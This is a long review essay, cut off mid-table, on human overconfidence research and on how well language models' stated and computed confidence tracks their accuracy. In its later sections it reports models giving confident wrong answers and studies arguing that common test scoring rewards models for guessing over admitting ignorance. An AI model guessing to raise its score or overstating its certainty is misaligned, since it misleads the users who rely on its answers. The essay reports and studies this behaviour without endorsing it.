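The 1977 results depend on which questions the researchers chose. Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, argue that people who write quizzes favour questions with surprising answers. "Which city is farther north, New York or Rome?" is a good quiz question because almost everyone gets it wrong. A quiz writer is unlikely to ask the same about Berlin and Rome, because most people know the answer.

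On their theory, a person who doesn't know an answer looks for a cue, and their confidence matches how reliable that cue is in everyday life. Asked which of two West German cities had more inhabitants, a person might choose the one with a football team in the top division. When only one of the cities had such a team, it was the larger city 91% of the time, so the person should be 91% confident. Suppose a quiz-writer takes 100 such pairs and keeps all nine exceptions but only 21 of the ordinary pairs. Someone who relies on football will still be 91% confident but will get only 21 of the 30 questions right, or 70%, and so will look overconfident despite having judged the cue's reliability correctly.

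Gigerenzer and colleagues knew of no earlier study of confidence in general knowledge that had drawn its questions at random from a defined set. For theirs, they took a random sample of 25 West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants and asked 80 students at the University of Konstanz about every possible pair. The students also answered 50 ordinary general-knowledge questions from an earlier study.

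| | General-knowledge questions | Random city pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average confidence | 66.7% | 70.8% |
| Accuracy | 52.9% | 71.7% |
| Overconfidence, in percentage points | 13.8 | −0.9 |
| Accuracy of answers called 100% certain | 72.4% | 90.8% |

On average, the students were not overconfident about the random city pairs, though they were still wrong on about 9% of the city questions they felt completely certain about. Overconfidence returned when the researchers looked only at 50 city pairs that were as hard as the general-knowledge questions, so the subject of the questions doesn't explain why it had disappeared.

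Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky objected that the city questions were easier. Overconfidence is usually greatest on hard questions and often turns into underconfidence on very easy ones, a pattern called the hard–easy effect. In an experiment by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, people judging whether children's drawings came from Europe or Asia were 68% confident but right 53% of the time.

To answer this objection, Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, collected results from 130 sets of two-choice questions. In 35 of the sets, the questions had been drawn at random. Average confidence was 73% on both the random and the selected questions, but accuracy was 72% on the random ones and 64% on the selected ones, so people were overconfident by 1 point and 9 points respectively. They then compared hard sets of both kinds on which accuracy was the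 same, about 65%. Overconfidence was 5 points on the random questions and 10 on the selected ones, so difficulty explains only part of the difference.

### Errors in writing down a number

Juslin and colleagues also think much of the hard–easy effect comes from how psychologists measure confidence. On a two-choice question, the scale runs from 50% to 100%. If a test is so hard that people are right half the time, nobody can be underconfident on average, because nobody can go below 50%, and if everyone gets everything right, nobody can be overconfident. Careless use of the scale will therefore look like overconfidence on hard tests and underconfidence on easy ones.

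*Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence* (Erev, Wallsten and Budescu, 1994) showed that random error can have a similar effect within a single test. Suppose a person's private confidence is perfectly calibrated and spread evenly between 50% and 100%, but random error typically shifts it by 14 points in either direction before they write it down, about the amount Juslin and colleagues estimated from their own data. If the person writes "100%" whenever the shifted number is above 95%, they will give that rating to some answers they privately thought 80% or 90% likely, and only about 90% of the answers marked "100%" will be correct. Gigerenzer and colleagues found almost exactly this for random city pairs, so random error alone could explain why those "certain" answers were sometimes wrong.

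In the random question sets from Juslin and colleagues' own laboratory, overconfidence was about 6 points higher for each 10-point fall in accuracy. After they corrected for the ends of the scale and for another statistical problem, the difference shrank to about 2 points, and the true figure could be zero.

Harvey (1997) objects that those who explain overconfidence by random error seem to be using the word for a different phenomenon from the one psychologists first set out to explain. Random error also fits the odds experiment less well, because it would have to multiply the odds by more than 100,000 to turn 9:1 into a million to one. People probably have no clear idea of what such odds mean and give an enormous number when they feel sure.

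So people show little general overconfidence on two-choice questions. It averages about 1 percentage point when researchers haven't hand-picked the questions, and perhaps 5 when the questions are hard. The 1977 experiments are still good evidence of how people respond to misleading questions, which they also meet outside the laboratory.

### Three kinds of overconfidence

Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, note that researchers have used "overconfidence" for three different errors. Overestimation is believing that you did better than you did, as when a student gets three answers right but thinks she got five. Overplacement is wrongly believing that you did better than other people. Overprecision is being too sure that a belief is accurate, whatever the belief is about.

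Overestimation and overplacement tend to occur on opposite kinds of task. Moore and Healy explain this by what people know. After a quiz, people have a rough idea of their own score and a worse idea of everyone else's, so they keep both guesses near what they expected beforehand, and other people's scores nearest of all. Suppose someone expected scores of about 5 out of 10, and everyone in fact got the same score:

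| | Hard quiz | Easy quiz |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone's real score | 2 | 8 |
| Guess at own score | 3 | 7 |
| Guess at other people's scores | 4 | 6 |

This person overestimates their score on the hard quiz but thinks they did worse than the others. On the easy quiz, they underestimate their score but think they did better than the others. Both mistakes are sensible guesses from poor information and don't require vanity.

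Overprecision is more persistent, and it is closest to what Burton means by false certainty. Researchers usually measure it by asking people for a range, such as a lowest and highest length for the Nile, that they are 90% sure contains the true figure. Soll, Palley and colleagues note in *Overconfidence in probability distributions* that such ranges contain the truth as little as 50% of the time. Plous cites a review of nearly 15,000 judgments in which the truth fell outside 32% of the ranges that people were 98% sure of.

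He also reprints a ten-question test of this kind that Edward Russo and Paul Schoemaker gave to more than 1,000 people. If everyone had been well calibrated, about 74% would have given ranges that contained at least nine of the true values, but fewer than 1% did. Questions such as the weight of an empty Boeing 747 are not a random sample of what people need to know, so the objection about trick questions applies too. Still, Moore and Healy report that changing how researchers ask the question changes the size of overprecision but does not reverse it.

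The 1977 experiments can't separate overprecision from overestimation. Someone who is too sure that absinthe is a precious stone shows overprecision, and also overestimates their chance of having answered correctly.

### What false certainty costs

Glenn Brier introduced the Brier score for weather forecasts in *Monthly Weather Review* in 1950. It averages the squared differences between stated probabilities and outcomes, so a lower score is better.

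Suppose a person answers ten questions and gets eight right. If they claimed 100% every time, the eight correct answers cost nothing and the two errors cost 1 each, for an average of 0.20. If they had claimed 80% every time, each correct answer would have cost 0.04 and each error 0.64, for an average of 0.16. In general, someone who states a probability *p* for answers that are right with probability *q* can expect a score of:

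*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The last term is the unavoidable penalty for not knowing the answer. The term before it is the penalty for poor calibration, which is zero only if the person states the true probability. Here that penalty is (1 − 0.8)², or 0.04.

This much overconfidence can waste a good deal of knowledge. In an experiment in *Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980), people answering under ordinary conditions were right 62.9% of the time, but their confidence ratings scored 0.246, where lower is better. Someone who tossed a coin for every answer and stated 50% confidence each time would have scored 0.25.

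The Brier score penalizes extreme claims only lightly, however. The people who gave odds of a million to one and were right 90% of the time would have scored about 0.10, compared with 0.09 if they had said 90%. But someone who bet money at those odds would risk a million dollars to win one, and if they were wrong one time in ten, they would lose about $100,000 per bet on average.

### Weather forecasters and bridge players

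Some people do much better. Plous compares weather forecasters' predictions of rain with physicians' estimates of the chance that patients had pneumonia. The forecasters were almost perfectly calibrated, and most of the physicians' estimates were too high.

Experience alone doesn't explain the difference, since physicians have plenty of it. In a 1965 study by Stuart Oskamp, eight clinical psychologists, 18 graduate students and six undergraduates read a patient's life story in four parts and answered the same multiple-choice questions after each part. After the first, they were right 26% of the time and 33% confident. Each further part made them more confident but not significantly more accurate, and by the end more than 90% of the participants were overconfident. The psychologists' ratings did not differ significantly from the undergraduates'.

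Weather forecasters have several advantages. They write down a number, so they can't later remember having been less sure. They find out within a day whether it rained, nobody can argue about the result, and the forecast doesn't affect the weather. They also forecast every day, not just days someone has picked to catch them out, so their questions are more like the random city pairs than a quiz. Their good calibration may therefore be due partly to fair questions as well as to feedback.

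Repeated feedback matters because people can learn very little about their overconfidence from a single result. According to Koriat and colleagues, answers that people call 90% certain are typically correct about 75% of the time. Someone who gives ten such answers will make two or three errors where they expected one, which anyone could put down to bad luck. Over 200 answers, they will make about 50 errors instead of 20, which is much harder to explain that way.

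Physicians may never learn whether a patient they sent home had pneumonia. If they prescribe treatment and the patient recovers, they can't tell whether the treatment was responsible. This may be part of the answer to the question that started Burton on his book, why capable doctors "know" that unproven treatments work. Most patients get better from most illnesses anyway, so a useless treatment will often be followed by a recovery that seems to confirm it. (The pneumonia estimates may also have been high for a better reason, since missing a case is worse than ordering an unnecessary X-ray.)

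Expert bridge players are another group with little or no overconfidence. In bridge, one side commits to winning a certain number of tricks, and both sides learn within minutes whether it has succeeded. But *Unskilled and optimistic* describes competitive players who predicted their results before each session and received accurate feedback afterwards. They kept making overconfident predictions, even though they knew how good they were compared with other players and remembered their past results without bias. This may be because players hope to do well in a session but have little reason to feel hopeful about the odds on a particular hand.

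Chess players show the same overconfidence on a larger scale. Tournament players have an official Elo rating that rises and falls with their results. *Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback* surveyed 3,388 rated players with an average of 18.8 years of tournament experience. On average, they put their true ability 89 points above their rating. Under the Elo formula, a player with an 89-point advantage should score about 63%, so these players in effect expected to beat people who were as good as they were. Rapid improvement, which ratings can lag behind, can hardly explain the gap for most people who have played for nearly two decades.

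Feedback therefore seems to work best when it concerns the kind of judgment people need to calibrate, and when they don't strongly want a particular answer. It may also be least effective for the most overconfident people. The Association for Psychological Science's *People Are Overly Confident in Their Own Knowledge, Despite Errors* describes experiments by Albert Mannes and Don Moore in which people estimated an uncertain quantity. The surer they were of their estimates, the less they adjusted them after learning how accurate they had been.

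### Training and reasons against

Warning people about overconfidence doesn't help much. Gigerenzer and colleagues told half of their students that most people overestimate their knowledge, and the warning made no difference. They also offered some students 20 marks or a bottle of French champagne for the best performance. Those who were offered the prize without the warning became more confident but no more accurate.

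Lichtenstein and Fischhoff tested whether practice with feedback would reduce overconfidence. Twelve people answered 200 questions in each of 11 sessions, and after each session they saw how well their stated probabilities had matched their accuracy. On questions of moderate difficulty, their overconfidence fell from 6.3 points to 2.0. Almost all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback, and it did not carry over to questions with different content.

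Koriat and colleagues tried a method that needs no feedback. They suspected that people look for evidence in favour of the answer they have chosen and neglect evidence against it. In their first experiment, 68 people answered ten questions in the ordinary way. Before answering another ten questions, they were asked to write down every reason they could think of for and against both possible answers. In a second experiment, 200 people chose an answer first and then gave only one or two reasons.

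| Reasons people listed | Overconfidence without listing | Overconfidence with listing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All reasons for and against | 9.1 | 2.8 |
| One reason for their answer | 9.8 | 9.4 |
| One reason against their answer | 7.4 | 5.2 |
| One reason of each kind | 6.7 | 5.7 |

Listing a reason in favour had almost no effect, presumably because people had already thought of one. Calibration improved modestly when people listed a reason against, but the fall in overconfidence was not statistically significant. People found it surprisingly hard to list reasons against. The researchers excluded 11 of the 66 people in that group because they had written only or mostly reasons in favour.

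Only 2.3 points of the large improvement in the first experiment came from lower confidence. The rest came from a 4-point rise in accuracy, which could have been chance. Even people who had written down reasons against their answer took little notice of them. Their confidence rose with the strength of the first reason for the answer they chose (a correlation of 0.66) but had no relation to the strength of the first reason against it (−0.02). This resembles the neglect of contrary evidence in judgments of faces and houses, and it fits poorly with Koriat's later self-consistency model, in which reasons against an answer should count toward the alternative.

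Later studies have had trouble repeating the result, including one by Fischhoff himself with Donald MacGregor in 1982 and one by Frank Yates and colleagues ten years later. Listing reasons against an answer takes little effort and probably does no harm, but the evidence that it reduces overconfidence is weaker than the technique's reputation suggests.

Training for forecasters has a better record. Welton Chang, Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and a colleague reported in 2016 on four years of tournaments, sponsored by American intelligence agencies, in which volunteers predicted political events. Some volunteers received less than an hour of training in how to reason about probabilities. Their Brier scores were 6% to 11% better than those of untrained volunteers. Someone who would have scored 0.20 without training would score about 0.18 or 0.19 with it, a small gain but a worthwhile one for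 less than an hour of training. Tournament questions also can't be chosen for their surprising answers, as quiz questions can, because nobody knows the answers yet.

### A new feeling or a new number

After training, a person who writes "75%" where they used to write "90%" may feel less certain than before, or may feel just as certain but have learned that 75% is the more accurate number for that feeling.

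The practice experiment suggests that people mainly learned to attach lower numbers to the same feeling of confidence. A single round of feedback was enough, as one would expect if they simply saw that their numbers were too high and lowered them. Koriat and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation, because people could have applied such a rule to any subject, and they didn't. But the participants may have learned only how hard one kind of question was, which wouldn't help them with another kind.

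Listing reasons involves no feedback, so it can't work by teaching people new labels. It may also have improved how well people's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. A measure of this, called resolution, doubled from 0.009 to 0.018 in the first experiment, though this difference, too, could have been due to chance. Relabelling can't produce such a change, because if a person calls every "90%" answer "75%", the same answers stay grouped together.

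The Konstanz students provide the best evidence that the feeling of certainty can persist even when a person knows better. After each block of 50 questions, Gigerenzer and colleagues asked them how many they thought they had got right. On the general-knowledge questions, the students' confidence in single answers was 13.8 percentage points too high, but their estimates of the total were only about one answer too low. At the end, the researchers asked what share of their "100% certain" answers had been correct, over both sets of questions. The students said 93%, which means they believed that about one in fourteen of the answers they had been completely certain of was wrong. The true figure was 88.8% correct.

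This is a closer parallel to the Müller-Lyer lines than most of Burton's examples. The students had an accurate view of their answers as a whole, but it apparently didn't change how certain they felt about each one. Soll and colleagues found something similar with ranges. People are aware of how much they don't know but don't know how to allow for it in the probabilities they give.

A forecaster who writes "70%" may feel 70% sure or may only have learned to write that number. Anyone who relies on the forecast can ignore the difference. It is more important for what people do when nobody asks them for a number. None of these experiments measured the feeling separately, but researchers could do so by letting people look up an answer for a small fee, before and after training. If training had changed only the number, people would write "75%" and still not pay to look up the answer.

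## Language models that state how sure they are

A language model's stated confidence is open to the same doubt as a human forecaster's, but researchers can also examine the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. A language model is a program that learns from an enormous amount of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models trained further to answer questions and follow instructions.

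### Three measures of confidence

A language model gives every possible next word a probability before it produces one. Researchers can multiply the probabilities of all the words in an answer to find how likely the model was to give it. Longer answers get lower probabilities just because they have more words, so researchers usually take an average per word. They can also ask the same question many times, with some randomness in the choice of words, and count how often the answers agree. Or they can ask the model for a confidence rating from 0% to 100%.

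These measures can disagree even when the model is working normally. Suppose a model is asked who wrote *Middlemarch* and gives "George Eliot" a probability of 45%, "It was George Eliot" 30%, "Mary Ann Evans" 20% and "Charlotte Brontë" 5%. George Eliot was Evans's pen name, so 95% of repeated answers would name the same person, although the most likely wording has a probability of only 45%. If someone then asks for a confidence rating, the model generates it like any other text, and it need not match either figure.

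Agreement among answers is close to what Koriat thinks human confidence reflects, and it has the same weakness. A model that has picked up a popular mistake will repeat it consistently. The confidence numbers that models state are also crude. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) cites a study in which more than 78% of ratings on a scale from 0 to 100 fell on three round numbers. Researchers often use stated confidence anyway, because companies don't always reveal their models' word probabilities.

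### What training on human feedback changed

In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic looked at the probabilities that models gave to the lettered options in multiple-choice tests. The largest models were fairly well calibrated, but both accuracy and calibration got worse when one option was replaced with "none of the above". The researchers also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right, much like Hart's test of the feeling of knowing. This ability carried over partly to new kinds of question, but the predictions were badly calibrated there.

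OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 compared the model before and after the training that made it a useful chatbot. In part of that training, people compare a model's answers, and engineers adjust the model to give more of the kind people prefer. After training, the average gap between confidence and accuracy on a set of multiple-choice exam questions grew from 0.7 to 7.4 percentage points. One plausible reason is that this training pushes probability towards the favoured answer without checking whether that probability matches how often the answer is right.

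Kadavath and colleagues had seen a similar distortion and mostly repaired it by making all the probabilities less extreme. On a question with two options, their correction amounts to dividing the log odds by 2.5, which turns 98% into 83%. Since a single fixed correction removed most of the distortion, the training had probably damaged calibration much more than sensitivity.

### How informative the signals are

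In more recent work, Cacioli gave 5,000 trivia questions to four small models that anyone can download. The models' confidence, measured as average word probability, separated right answers from wrong ones moderately well, with a sensitivity of 0.76 to 0.85 depending on the model, where 0.5 is chance.

An earlier version of Cacioli's paper reported that the more accurate a model was, the less informative its confidence. He withdrew the claim after finding that his marking program missed many correct answers inside longer sentences, and more for some models than others. With better marking, the pattern weakened on the trivia questions and disappeared on a second set. Psychologists who use two-choice questions seldom have this problem, but any measurement of a model's confidence in free-form answers depends on how those answers are marked.

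Servajean and Servajean tested three larger models, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508, on tasks with two possible answers. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had removed the word "the" from it. The two-choice format let the researchers calculate meta-d′, the measure used for people judging dots. Its ratio to d′ was between 0.5 and 1 for every model and task, so the confidence ratings reflected more than half of the available evidence but not all of it. The models also required more evidence before giving an answer that the instructions described as risky.

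### Before and after solving a problem

Kale (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to rate their chances of solving each problem before trying it. The models then answered and rated the chance that their answer was correct. The problems were 750 trivia questions, 500 mathematics problems from an online forum and 400 logic puzzles. The gap in the table is the average difference, in percentage points, between confidence and accuracy within groups of answers with similar ratings.

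| Model and task | Gap before | Gap after | Sensitivity before | Sensitivity after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4, trivia | 19.5 | 19.4 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4, mathematics | 38.1 | 31.5 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4, logic | 48.3 | 28.6 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, trivia | 7.1 | 7.7 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, mathematics | 18.8 | 10.8 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, logic | 34.1 | 47.2 | 0.77 | 0.70 |

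Seeing the answer usually made confidence ratings more informative. Claude's ratings of mathematics problems were no better than chance beforehand and fairly informative afterwards. Seeing the answer made little difference on trivia, where there is hardly any working to inspect. On logic puzzles Claude's ratings got worse, and Kale suggests that writing out a chain of reasoning can create false certainty.

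That may be right, but the experiment also limited every answer to 450 tokens, or a few hundred words, which is very little for a hard puzzle. The models had no information about this limit when they estimated their chances beforehand, so some of the large gaps on mathematics and logic could come from unfinished answers.

Kale also translated the questions into Marathi, a language of western India, which changed calibration only slightly. But both models did much worse on 201 questions that Marathi speakers had written about local news, such as where in the city of Nashik a tribunal had halted tree-felling in 2022. When GPT-5.4 rated its certainty before answering, its gap was 42 points and its sensitivity 0.52, so its ratings were almost useless. Burton's comparison with neural networks predicts that certainty should be a poor guide on unfamiliar topics, and this result fits that prediction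 better than Koriat's results with people do. However, as Kale acknowledges, the local questions also differed from the trivia in other ways.

In Kale's analysis of 200 wrong answers, models' confidence was higher for invented facts than for other errors, averaging 84% beforehand and 76% afterwards. The difference comes partly from the definitions, because the people who sorted the errors counted an answer as invented only if the model had given it "confidently", and put hedged answers in another category.

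### Hard problems and bad answers

Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, ran a similar test on nine models with 100 problems in science, coding and images. The standards were a sensitivity of at least 0.60 and a gap of no more than 15 points between ratings and accuracy, both before and after solving. Most models met the sensitivity standard, but only Claude Sonnet 4.6 met them all. GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, resembled Judge A, whose ratings of 100% and 99% separated right from wrong perfectly. After solving, GPT-OSS gave ratings with a sensitivity of 0.87, but they were 41 points away from its accuracy.

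Such a model is easy to correct. Cao and colleagues trained a small program for each model to convert its two ratings into a probability, using problems whose results were known. GPT-OSS's gap fell to 6 points. (They picked the best of 134 versions of the program for each model, which probably flatters the figure somewhat.)

Claude Sonnet 4.6's gap after solving was 11 points in this study and 47 on Kale's logic puzzles. A model's calibration, like a person's, varies with the questions, so calling a model "well calibrated" means little without saying which questions it answered.

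On their own, models did not reliably reason for longer about problems to which they had given low confidence ratings. Cao and colleagues built a control program that made Claude Sonnet 4.6 try again when its ratings were low and then choose among its attempts. Accuracy over 1,859 problems rose from 48.3% to 56.9%. It rose from 16% to 42% on problems with a low first rating and fell slightly, from 67% to 64%, on those with a high one.

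It isn't clear how much of this gain came from the ratings. In a smaller test on 100 problems, accuracy was 47.0% with retries guided by confidence and 45.7% with the same number of random retries. With so few problems, the difference could easily be due to chance.

The ratings were also of little use for choosing among several attempts at the same problem. They typically varied by about 5 points between attempts, compared with 27 points between problems. The model's confidence thus seems to reflect how hard a problem looks much more than whether a particular answer is right. The monkeys that judged moving dots did better in this respect, since their use of the safe option improved their accuracy even when the dots were identical.

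### Why a test can reward guessing

A model may have low confidence in an answer and give it anyway. Adam Kalai and three colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that the usual way of marking tests encourages such guessing. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

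Some errors of this kind are hard to avoid, because a model can't use patterns in its training text to work out a birthday it has barely seen. But it could say that it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for saying so. On such a test, a right answer scores 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right scores higher on average than admitting ignorance.

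They propose that tests should state a threshold, *t*, and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each error. An answer with a probability *p* of being right then scores, on average:

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

Multiplying by 1 − *t* gives *p*(1 − *t*) − (1 − *p*)*t*, which simplifies to *p* − *t*. The average score is therefore positive only when *p* is greater than *t*, so the best policy is to answer when confidence exceeds the stated threshold.

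| Chance of being right | No penalty | *t* = 50% (lose 1) | *t* = 75% (lose 3) | *t* = 90% (lose 9) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.10 | −0.80 | −2.60 | −8.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

OpenAI published an example of how much the scoring method matters. On a test of short factual questions, its older model o4-mini was right 24% of the time, wrong 75% of the time, and declined to answer 1% of the time. GPT-5-thinking-mini was right 22% of the time, wrong 26% of the time, and declined to answer 52% of the time. If only right answers count, o4-mini scores higher. If each right answer earns a point and each error loses one, o4-mini scores −51 per 100 questions and GPT-5-thinking-mini scores −4.

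The arithmetic is correct, but it shows only what a model should do to get a high score. It explains how real models behave to the extent that companies train or select them for such scores, which seems likely but is hard to measure from outside. A penalty also can't help a model whose confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. GPT-5.4's confidence on the Marathi news questions, for example, would have been little use for choosing which ones to decline.

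### How often leading models guess

The testing company Artificial Analysis does penalise errors in its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* test, which covers factual questions in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. The test uses the scheme with a threshold of 50%, so its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining.

Artificial Analysis also publishes what it calls a hallucination rate. Of the questions a model did not answer correctly, this is the share it answered wrongly instead of declining or answering partly. In November 2026 the rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for its GPT-6.2 Sol, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). This doesn't mean that 59% of Astra's answers were wrong. If Astra had answered 70% of all questions correctly, for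 example, it would have been wrong on 59% of the remaining 30%, or about 18% of the total.

Google's models guessed far less, with rates of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was at 50% in October, a figure from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Since the net score is right answers minus wrong ones, any two of the published figures are enough to work out the rest approximately:

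| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly answered | Hallucination rate | Net score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% | 48 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | about 70% | 46 |

Claude Fable 5.1 had the most right answers of any model on that page, and Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score. Per 100 questions, Fable gave about 9 more right answers and 17 more wrong answers than Gemini, so it is better only if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right answer does good.

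A model that declines a question also loses the chance to answer it correctly. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate but was not among the top three for net score, so it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. A high rate doesn't show that a model was confident in its wrong answers, since it may have been guessing, as students do in exams. To find out, someone would also have to record its confidence.

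Incentives may be starting to change. Artificial Analysis (2026) gives this test 15% of the weight in its main ranking of models, with 10% for right answers and 5% for avoiding hallucinations. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and declines the other 40. If it guesses on one of those 40 and is right, it gains 0.1 points in the ranking. If it is wrong, its hallucination rate rises from 0% to 2.5%, and it loses 0.125 points, assuming the hallucination part of the score is 100% minus that rate. Guessing therefore raises its expected score only if the chance of being right is above about 56%, even though right answers have twice the weight.

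### Readers and long explanations

Chatbots seldom show users the probability that an answer is correct. They give an explanation instead, which can be just as fluent when the answer is wrong. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues showed people answers from language models and asked how likely each one was to be correct. When the answers came with the models' ordinary explanations, people overestimated how accurate the answers were.

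Steyvers and colleagues then changed the length of the explanations. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, although the extra text did not make the answers more accurate or help people tell right ones from wrong ones. Length may well be a reasonable clue with human speakers, because someone who knows a subject usually has more to say about it. A language model can easily produce another paragraph on anything, so length is a much weaker clue with a chatbot.

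When the researchers changed the wording of the explanations to express doubt where the model's own probabilities were low and assurance where they were high, people's confidence moved closer to the models' accuracy, and they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models' probabilities already contained some information about which answers were likely to be right, but their ordinary explanations did not convey it.

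## What a language model's confidence is computed from

Even when a language model's probabilities are informative, it isn't obvious what determines them. A high probability might reflect how easy the question looks, or how strongly the model favours one answer over the others. Koriat studied the same problem in people and concluded that their confidence tracks how likely they would be to choose the same answer again. Researchers can test such ideas more directly in a model, because they can read its probabilities and change its internal activity.

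### Ten models that predict their own accuracy

In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten fairly small open models to predict how well they would do on a multiple-choice question before answering it. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

The researchers calculated two numbers from the probabilities that a model gave to the options. Accuracy was the probability of the correct option. Consistency was how concentrated the probabilities were, whichever option they favoured:

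consistency = 1 − *H* ÷ log *M*

Here *M* is the number of options and *H* is the entropy of the probabilities, −Σ *p* log *p*, which is largest when all the options are equally likely. Consistency is 0 if the model spreads its probability evenly and 1 if it puts everything on one option. With four options, and any remaining probability split equally, the two numbers can come apart like this:

| What the model does | Accuracy | Consistency |
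| --- | --- | --- |
| Puts 90% on the right option | 90% | 0.69 |
| Puts 25% on every option | 25% | 0 |
| Puts 90% on one wrong option | 3% | 0.69 |

Yax and colleagues added a small readout to each model and trained the two together to predict accuracy. They tested the models on topics left out of the training, such as ophthalmology and philosophy. Before training, the confidence percentages that the models stated in words had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.04). Afterwards, the readout's predictions had a correlation of 0.73. Some of this gain may come from using a readout instead of words. The training also left the models unable to answer questions, so each one had learned to predict the accuracy of its earlier version.

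The training target was accuracy, but the predictions sometimes followed consistency more closely. For one model, Qwen3.5-9B, the predictions on new medical topics had a correlation of 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. In arithmetic, the correlations were 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency.

The difference seems to depend on how close the test questions are to the training questions. In arithmetic, the researchers held back only multiplication by a single digit, and the models trained on harder multiplication and on single-digit addition. No training topic was that close to ophthalmology. When models trained on arithmetic predicted their results in medicine or science, their predictions followed consistency there too. Over 38,581 test questions, the further a question was from the training material, the more the predictions followed consistency instead of accuracy.

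The predictions also followed consistency first, and did so on every dataset early in training. With more training on medicine or science, the models learned to predict their accuracy on the training questions almost perfectly, but this didn't extend to new topics. Yax and colleagues compare this later skill to that of an observer who has watched a person take many arithmetic tests and can predict the next arithmetic result but not the result in history. Similarly, the people who practised with feedback on their confidence improved, but their improvement did not carry over to questions with different content.

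Yax and colleagues repeated everything with the readout halfway through the network, because a readout at the last stage, where the model computes the probabilities of its answers, might simply copy those probabilities. The halfway readout's predictions were less accurate (an average correlation of 0.55) but still followed consistency, so copying can't fully explain the results. The special advantage for accuracy in arithmetic mostly disappeared.

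### Why consistent errors escape

Consistency is the same in the first and third rows of the table, so a prediction based only on it is the same for a firm right answer and a firm wrong one. Suppose a model puts 90% on one option in each of ten questions. That option is right in eight of them, and in the other two the model puts 3% on the right option. If nothing else distinguishes the ten questions, the best prediction for each is their average accuracy, 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 3%, or about 73%. This prediction is perfectly calibrated on average but far too high for the two questions where the model favors a wrong option.

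On the medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B's predictions of its own accuracy were good where it usually chose the right option and much too high where it reliably chose a wrong one. They never fell below 25%, the score from guessing, even on the many questions where its accuracy was close to zero.

Yax and colleagues think such errors may be undetectable from inside a model, because models learn from both true and false statements, and both can leave the same internal trace, as in the example of Sydney and Canberra. This applies most clearly to the kind of test they used, since a model that can work through a problem or look up a source has other ways to find a mistake. The experiment also left out the largest models.

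### Whose ability does the confidence describe?

Unlike a consistency signal, the confidence a model expresses in words may not be specific to that model. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) asked 20 models from seven developers whether they could answer questions on six tests, including general knowledge, law and mathematics, and compared the models' replies with their results.

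The models largely agreed on which general-knowledge questions were hard. They differed mainly in how easy a question had to be for them to answer "yes". Moran and Whiting then compared pairs of models on questions where only one answered that it could succeed. If confidence reflects a model's own abilities, the more confident model should tend to do better on these questions. The average correlation was only 0.037 for general knowledge and 0.072 for one of the mathematics tests.

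Even these small figures overstate the models' self-knowledge. A model that gets every problem wrong and always answers "no" when asked whether it can solve one will appear to have self-knowledge when compared with a stronger, more confident model, even though its answer never varies with the question. When Moran and Whiting compared only models with similar overall accuracy, the relation disappeared everywhere except in mathematics. There it came from pairs in which only one model had been trained to reason at length. When asked whether they could solve a problem, the reasoning models often solved it first and then reported how it had gone, which is a good way to find out but doesn't require knowing their abilities in advance.

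They also made seven comparisons, each for one model on one test, to see whether the model's own confidence or the average confidence of all the models better predicted that model's results. The model's own confidence came from 20 repeated replies.

| Model and test | Sensitivity of its own confidence | Sensitivity of the average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3 Haiku, general knowledge | 0.62 | 0.75 |
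| GPT-4o, general knowledge | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o, mathematics | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| Gemini Flash, law | 0.47 | 0.53 |

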